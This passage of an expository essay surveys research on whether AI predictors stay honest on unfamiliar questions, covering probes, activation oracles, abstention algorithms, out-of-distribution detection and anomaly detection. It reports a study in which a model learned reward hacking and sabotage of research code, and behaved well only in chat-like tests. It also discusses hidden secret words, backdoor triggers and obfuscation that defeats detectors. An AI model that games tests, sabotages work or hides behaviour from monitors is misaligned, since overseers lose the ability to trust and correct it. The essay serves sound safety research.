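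These models were favourable cases, however. They had learned the correct answers to Alice's questions in the same training that taught them Bob's mistakes, so the correct answers were probably easy to find. A predictor whose training never rewarded working out the truth about new questions might contain nothing for the probe to detect. Some methods were also fragile. When the researchers varied the wording of the prompts for one model, the share recovered by a method that needs no labels fell from 67% to about zero, while the share recovered by the best method with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

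In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary words, whereas a probe gives a single number. The researchers inserted activations from a target model into the prompt of a second model, the activation oracle, with a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?"

This tests the objection well because the researchers knew what was in the training set and chose very different test questions. The training set had about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a target model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after a passage. All the training activations came from the original target models, while several of the tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret.

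In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word was in neither the prompt nor the text that the model wrote. The activation oracle identified it in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another test, it uncovered a hidden instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. Activation oracles were the best method on three of four tasks. More varied training helped, and the full mixture of training data gave the best result in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task tested.

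Some of what an oracle learns from a fixed set of questions carries over to very different ones. But the oracle still got the secret word wrong in 79% of cases, and comparing it with other methods can't show why. The activations may not have contained the word in a readable form, or the oracle may have learned to look for the wrong thing. Researchers could test this by training an oracle on some of the models with secret words and testing it on the others. If it did much better, the activations must have contained the word in a readable form.

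### Good behaviour only where training taught it

The clearest case of behaviour that depends on how closely a situation resembles training comes from a November 2025 study by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The study is about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in training by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where those cheats were possible. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as trying to sabotage research code. The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, with prompts that resembled chatbot conversations.

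After safety training, the model behaved well in tests that looked like conversations but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools such as a code editor. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

Lack of ability probably doesn't explain the cheating, because the same model behaved well in conversation. A single rule for all settings doesn't fit well either, unless the rule itself mentions the setting. The model seems to switch between behaviors, with "Is this a conversation?" as the question classifier. This doesn't require it to recognize whether a situation appeared in training. The safety training covered conversations and the cheating took place in programming tasks, so the model may have learned a different habit in each.

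This also explains why the new answers were worse. The second rule, g, came from an earlier stage of training that had rewarded bad behaviour, and the later stage didn't change it. Similarly, an oracle might first learn to please its readers and then be trained for accuracy only on questions with recorded outcomes. It might keep giving answers that please them on all other questions.

This result makes the work on emergent misalignment less reassuring. In that work, models tended to apply what they learned in one subject to all subjects. The cheating did generalise in this way, but the safety training didn't generalise from conversations to agentic tasks. Whether training favours a uniform rule seems to depend on what the model is being taught and what it learned before.

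More varied safety training helped, as one would expect if the model had treated unfamiliar settings differently. Another remedy that worked was telling the model, during the programming tasks, that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The tasks and rewards were the same, so the instructions must have changed what the model learned to do elsewhere.

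### Questions without an answer key

Every score in these studies depends on an answer key. Bilingual speakers would supply it for the French sentences, textbooks supplied it for college physics, and the researchers who hid the secret words already knew them. This limits what the results can show about questions whose answers nobody can check.

Clymer and colleagues compare their tasks to a wind tunnel, where engineers test parts of an aircraft before anyone flies it. An oracle's record on their 69 pairs would predict how well it handles the next change if that change were drawn at random from the same pool as the pairs. But the pool can't include a change from checkable to uncheckable questions, because nobody could score the answers to the uncheckable ones. Relying on the record for that change therefore requires an argument, beyond the test scores, that the new questions resemble the old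 ones in the ways that matter.

A predictor that imitated the best human expert could also get full marks in nearly all of these experiments. A professor knows the answers to Hase and colleagues' hard questions, so a model that does well on them after training on easy questions may have learned to answer like a professor, though not like a schoolchild. The results of Burns and colleagues are likewise evidence against imitation of one weak supervisor, but they don't rule out imitation of a better one. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that models could do well on all of their tasks by imitating human judgment, and suggest testing models on something they already do better than people, such as predicting the next word of a text.

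Mallen and colleagues' probes have the same limitation. Suppose the department trains a probe on forecasts with known outcomes and then applies it to the question of whether unemployment would have been lower without the tax reform. The probe's output may be 70%. This could be the predictor's own estimate or its estimate of what most economists believe. Also training the probe on old questions that most economists got wrong would help only with mistakes that somebody has since discovered.

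It is easier to extrapolate from bad results than from good ones. If a model that understands French tone well doesn't report it accurately, we have little reason to expect accurate reports about things that no person understands. Christiano said he would be fairly sceptical of anyone who accepted such a failure in current models and expected it to disappear just because later models are smarter. The commenter who predicted a negative result pointed out that it would not affect another plan, using AI systems to help people check more of the answers themselves.

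## Using the classifier to refuse a question or ask for help

If a predictor can tell new questions from familiar ones, its designers probably can too. They could have the oracle refuse the questions that look new, or pass them to a person. A switching rule would then do no harm, because nobody would act on g's answers.

Abstaining also avoids the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, which assume that the learner must answer every question. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee for every possible shift requires either assumptions about the data or permission to leave some questions unanswered.

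### Refusing where a rival predictor disagrees

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give an algorithm with a guarantee of this kind. It needs D, a batch of new questions without answers, and a class H of possible predictors. The steps are:

1. Fit a predictor h from H to D.
2. Search H for a rival that agrees with h on all of D and disagrees with it on as many of the new questions as possible.
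3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the new questions, refuse every question on which they disagree. Then repeat step 2, ignoring the questions already refused.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer the rest.

Suppose a tax credit goes to everyone whose income is below some limit, and the oracle has to work out the limit from past cases. In D, everyone with an income up to 30,000 got the credit, and nobody with 40,000 or more did. H contains one rule for each possible limit, and h puts the limit at 35,000. The office sets ε at 5% and has 100 new cases. Of these, 25 have incomes between 30,000 and 35,000, 15 between 35,000 and 40,000, and 60 outside both ranges.

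| Round | Rival's limit | New cases in dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just above 30,000 | 25 | Refuse them |
| 2 | Just below 40,000 | 15 | Refuse them |
| 3 | Any limit that fits D | 0 | Stop and answer the other 60 |

The 60 answers are right no matter where the true limit lies. If just three of the new cases had fallen between 35,000 and 40,000, the algorithm would have stopped after one round and answered those three, possibly wrongly.

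If the correct rule is somewhere in H, h answers at most 5% of the new cases wrongly. The correct rule agrees with h on D, since both fit D perfectly. If h had answered more than 5% of the new cases wrongly, the correct rule would be a rival with more than 5% in dispute, so the algorithm could not have stopped. The engineers don't need to know which rule is correct.

The algorithm also refuses few familiar questions. It never refuses one in D, so it is unlikely to refuse many others from the same distribution. For n training questions, n new ones and a class with VC dimension V, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

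share of new questions answered wrongly ≤ 2ε\*

share of familiar questions refused ≤ ε\*

where ε\* = √( 8V·ln(2n) / n ) + 8·ln(16/δ) / n

The engineers run the algorithm with ε set to ε\*. The factor of two allows for new questions not in the batch.

V is 1 for the income rules. With 10,000 questions of each kind and 95% confidence, ε\* is about 9%, so the oracle answers at most 19% of new questions wrongly. The word-based classifiers of Amazon reviews have a VC dimension of 1,601, so the engineers would need about 100 million questions of each kind to bring ε\* down to 5%.

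The guarantee holds however different the new questions are. A version for a fixed batch holds even if an adversary chooses the questions after studying h. But the correct rule must be in H and must be the same for D and D\*. If the best rule in H gets a share η of both old and new questions wrong, no algorithm can guarantee that the rates of errors on new questions and refusals of old ones are both below √(η/8). That limit is 5% if η is 2%. If η is 20%, which is more typical of forecasting, it is about 16%.

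Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters. Half of the images in each test showed the same letters. The other half were capitals in one test and, in another, thousands of near-copies of images that an adversary knew the classifier got wrong. An existing method, which decides what to refuse without seeing the new images, had an error rate of 0.8% in the test with capitals but 77% in the test with the adversary.

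In both tests, a simplified variant of the algorithm trained a second classifier to tell old images from new ones and refused those that looked new. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and refused few ordinary letters. Examining images in a batch helps because each of the adversary's images looks normal on its own, but 3,000 near-copies of one image do not look normal together.

### Certifying a whole set of new questions

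The search for the best rival can take far too long, even for simple classes of rules. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, obtain faster algorithms by letting the learner reject the whole set of new questions. If the learner accepts the set, its predictor must get at most a fraction ε of the new questions wrong. If old and new questions come from the same distribution, the learner must accept. Both requirements must hold with high probability.

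In their general method, the learner calculates how common each feature, and each combination of up to k features, is in each set. One such combination is "mentions an election and a recession". If any of these frequencies differs noticeably between the two sets, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to D and uses that to answer.

This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if the averages match, two polynomials that nearly agree on old questions also nearly agree on new ones. The correct rule must fit closely between two polynomials, but it doesn't have to be a polynomial itself. With 100 features and k = 4, the learner has to compare about 4.6 million averages.

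The method makes no assumption about the new questions, but the old ones must follow a simple known distribution, such as a bell curve or independent coin tosses. Klivans and colleagues also prove that certification can be much harder than ordinary learning. One example is the class of rules in which changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". Certifying these rules takes time exponential in the number of features, whereas learning them without a shift takes time exponential in roughly the square root of that number.

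The test doesn't detect whether the right answers have changed. If the statistics office redefines unemployment in 2027 but the questions keep the same wording, the test will accept them. When no rule in H is perfect on both sets, the guarantee allows an error of ε plus a multiple of λ (the combined error of the best joint rule), and the researchers prove that no algorithm can avoid depending on λ.

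Several recent papers extend this work. One of them, *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025), gives efficient algorithms for questions with numerical answers, including for neural networks with one hidden layer, though a language model has far more layers.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that rejecting whole sets is as hard as refusing single questions without assumptions about the distribution of D. A learner that rejects a set has detected a difference between old and new questions. Engineers can run it again on smaller and smaller regions to find those that contain almost only new questions, and refuse only the questions in those regions.

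Computer scientists already had strong reasons to think that refusing single questions is intractable without such assumptions, even for linear classifiers. With this result, those reasons also apply to rejecting whole sets. The researchers also found a way around the problem for linear classifiers by letting the learner choose questions of its own and get the answers before it sees the new questions.

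Algorithms that make assumptions about D are getting faster. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives much faster algorithms for refusing single questions under rules of the form "P and Q, or R and S". The original definition of certification lets a learner reject a set because of a tiny, harmless shift. The paper's method also yields a learner that must accept whenever the training and test distributions are close enough in total variation.

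*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightens the guarantee for cases where no rule is perfect. Suppose the best joint rule gets 18% of old questions and 22% of new ones wrong, and no rule in H does better on the old ones. The usual guarantee then limits the error on new questions to 18 + (18 + 22) = 58%, ignoring ε.

Under the new benchmark, the predictor may disagree with each rule in H on new questions no more often than that rule is wrong on old ones. It can therefore disagree with the best joint rule on at most 18% of new questions. When they agree, the predictor is wrong only if that rule is, which happens on at most 22% of new questions, so the predictor is wrong on at most 40% of them. Engineers can test whether a predictor meets the benchmark without any answers to new questions, but they still can't measure the 22%.

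### Asking when plausible predictors disagree

If someone can supply the answer, the oracle can ask for it instead of refusing. Unlike random checks, these requests focus on questions where the answer is in doubt.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that may say "I don't know" but must never give a wrong answer. After each "I don't know", the learner sees the correct answer. The number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a fixed limit, whatever the questions and their order.

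The simplest such learner keeps a list of every rule that fits the answers so far. If all the rules give the same answer to a question, the learner gives that answer. If they differ, it outputs "I don't know" to request the correct answer, then removes the rules that were wrong. Each request removes at least one rule, so a learner that starts with N rules makes at most N − 1 requests.

In the paper's example, a fight breaks out at a bar whenever one regular, the troublemaker, is there without another, the peacemaker. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 89 times before it can predict every evening. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group of guests could have to say it 1,024 times.

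This learner handles a switching rule well. Suppose its list contains f and a rule that reverses f's answers after 2025. The two disagree about the first question on 2027, and the correct answer to that question rules one of them out. But the answer to a forecasting question may not arrive until 2028, and until then the learner must say "I don't know" to every question about years after 2025. If the list contains a million switching rules, each reversing f's answer to a different question, the learner might have to ask for help a million times.

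A learner that isn't allowed to make mistakes may have to ask for help many times, even when the rule is simple. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if certain conditions out of 40 all hold, and the learner must find out which. A learner that guesses "no" when in doubt makes at most 41 mistakes. According to Li, Littman and Walsh, a learner that may not guess can need a number of requests for help that grows as 2 to the power of half the number of conditions, or on the order of a million for 40 conditions.

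*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) extends the idea to answers that involve chance. Its system imitates a person (the demonstrator) and can ask what the demonstrator would do. The system gives each possible model of the demonstrator a weight and updates the weights with Bayes' rule. It treats a model as plausible if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models at least as likely, including itself.

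The imitator gives each possible answer with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. For example, if one model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.7, the imitator answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.1. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.2.

As long as the true model is among those it takes seriously, the imitator never gives an answer on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A switching rule with enough weight can make it ask more often, but can't make it give a bad answer. If w is the true model's initial weight, the chance that the true model ever drops out is at most α/w. Cohen and colleagues also limit the requests. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and A is the number of possible answers, then

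expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ A·α⁻³·(24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, requests become rarer over time, though they may never stop completely. The sum adds the cubes of the request probabilities, so many small probabilities can fit within the limit. A step with a 10% chance of a request adds only 0.001 to the sum.

In a toy example, the demonstrator is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and the imitator starts with 531,441 possible models of her. Over 32,768 steps, it asked her for help 487 times on average, and no client quit. Only about three eighths of the steps involved a client's request, so it needed help with roughly 4% of those steps. With the example's α, equal initial weights and 17 possible actions, the theorem's limit on how often the imitator asks for help is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, far more than the number of steps.

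The researchers name two main weaknesses. The true model must be among the hypotheses, which they say is often unrealistic, and someone must choose α well, which requires an estimate of w. Data can raise the true model's weight by eliminating other models, but it can't eliminate those that fit D equally well. So if the correct rule needs 20 extra bits to describe a new definition of unemployment starting in 2027, it keeps only about a millionth of the weight of the rule without the change. The engineers would have to set α below a millionth to keep the correct rule, and the imitator would then also keep many false switching rules.

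If the demonstrator is an economist and the question is the one about the tax reform, the imitator is a human simulator by design.

### Recognising a new question without a sample

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, uses a batch of new questions to decide which ones to refuse. An oracle that answers questions one at a time may have only familiar questions to learn from. Its detector must then recognise unfamiliar questions without having seen any, a task called out-of-distribution detection.

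*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) examines when a detector can learn to tell new questions from familiar ones. In one of the settings it analyses, a class of detectors is learnable only if it contains every possible function, except perhaps the one that labels everything as new. If any other function is missing, then for some mix of familiar and new questions, every detector in the class makes mistakes about the new ones. Such a class is usually far too large for a fixed dataset to narrow down.

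Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that detection works reasonably well in practice, and that the theory is pessimistic partly because it requires uniform learnability, which means one amount of data must be enough for every case. If the amount can vary by case, several of the negative results become positive. The department could then hope for a working detector, but it wouldn't know in advance how many questions the detector needed.

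### Refusing the questions the oracle was built for

With a perfect detector, an oracle that refuses every new question would make no mistakes, but it would be useless because all of the department's 1,000 questions are new. An oracle that answered only what Das and colleagues' word-counting classifier recognised as old would come close to this, refusing 95% of questions based on the newer Wikipedia pages.

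Refusing only where a rival disagrees leads to fewer needless refusals if H is small. The income rules in the tax example ignore the date, so a case from 2028 with an income of 20,000 gets an answer. But a language model's H also contains rules that depend on the date, such as one that reverses h's answers after 2025. Rejectron would find this rival in the first round and refuse all 1,000 questions. Its guarantee allows this because it only limits refusals on new questions to ε\* plus the total variation distance, which is 1 here.

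The engineers could exclude such rivals from H, but that would assume that neither the correct rule nor the trained predictor changes after 2025, which is the point in dispute. The algorithm can't distinguish a switch the predictor has learned from one it could have learned but didn't.

### Looking for unusual reasons instead of unusual questions

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to make this distinction by looking inside the predictor. Engineers record its internal activity on familiar questions, where they know the answers are good. They then flag any answer the predictor produces in an unusual way, and the oracle withholds that answer or refers it to a person. If the predictor forecasts inflation in 2028 by the same process it used for 2019, the answer passes, even though the question is new. If a switch sends the question to g, the internal activity should look different.

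Even an imperfect detector could be useful. Suppose a switch produces 50 of the department's 1,000 new answers, and the detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. The oracle would withhold 45 bad answers and 95 others, and give the remaining 860, only five of them from the switch.

Real detectors are not yet this dependable. Mallen and colleagues could separate the two kinds of question very well on average in models they had built to switch. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of internal features and scoring rules on models of this type. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked on all models and tasks. The researchers think the technique may be good enough when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and ways to evaluate them. For the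 tax question, the department would have no answer key to check whether its chosen detector works.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies how well such detection could work against a deliberate opponent. An attacker alters a function so that it gives a wrong output on a randomly chosen input, called the trigger. A defender who has the function must recognise the trigger when it arrives. Defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it if computing power is unlimited. Defence is easier than learning under realistic limits on computation, but it is impossible if the class is rich enough for obfuscation. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that nobody can efficiently work out what is hidden in it.

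Large neural networks may well be rich enough for this. But the theorem is about an attacker who hides the trigger on purpose, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would hide a switch so thoroughly.

Anomaly detection also can't find a fault that was present from the start. A human simulator follows one rule throughout, so its internal activity needn't look unusual on the tax question. Anomaly detection may also flag a predictor that reasons correctly, for example if a new monetary policy in 2028 requires a kind of reasoning that no question in D required.
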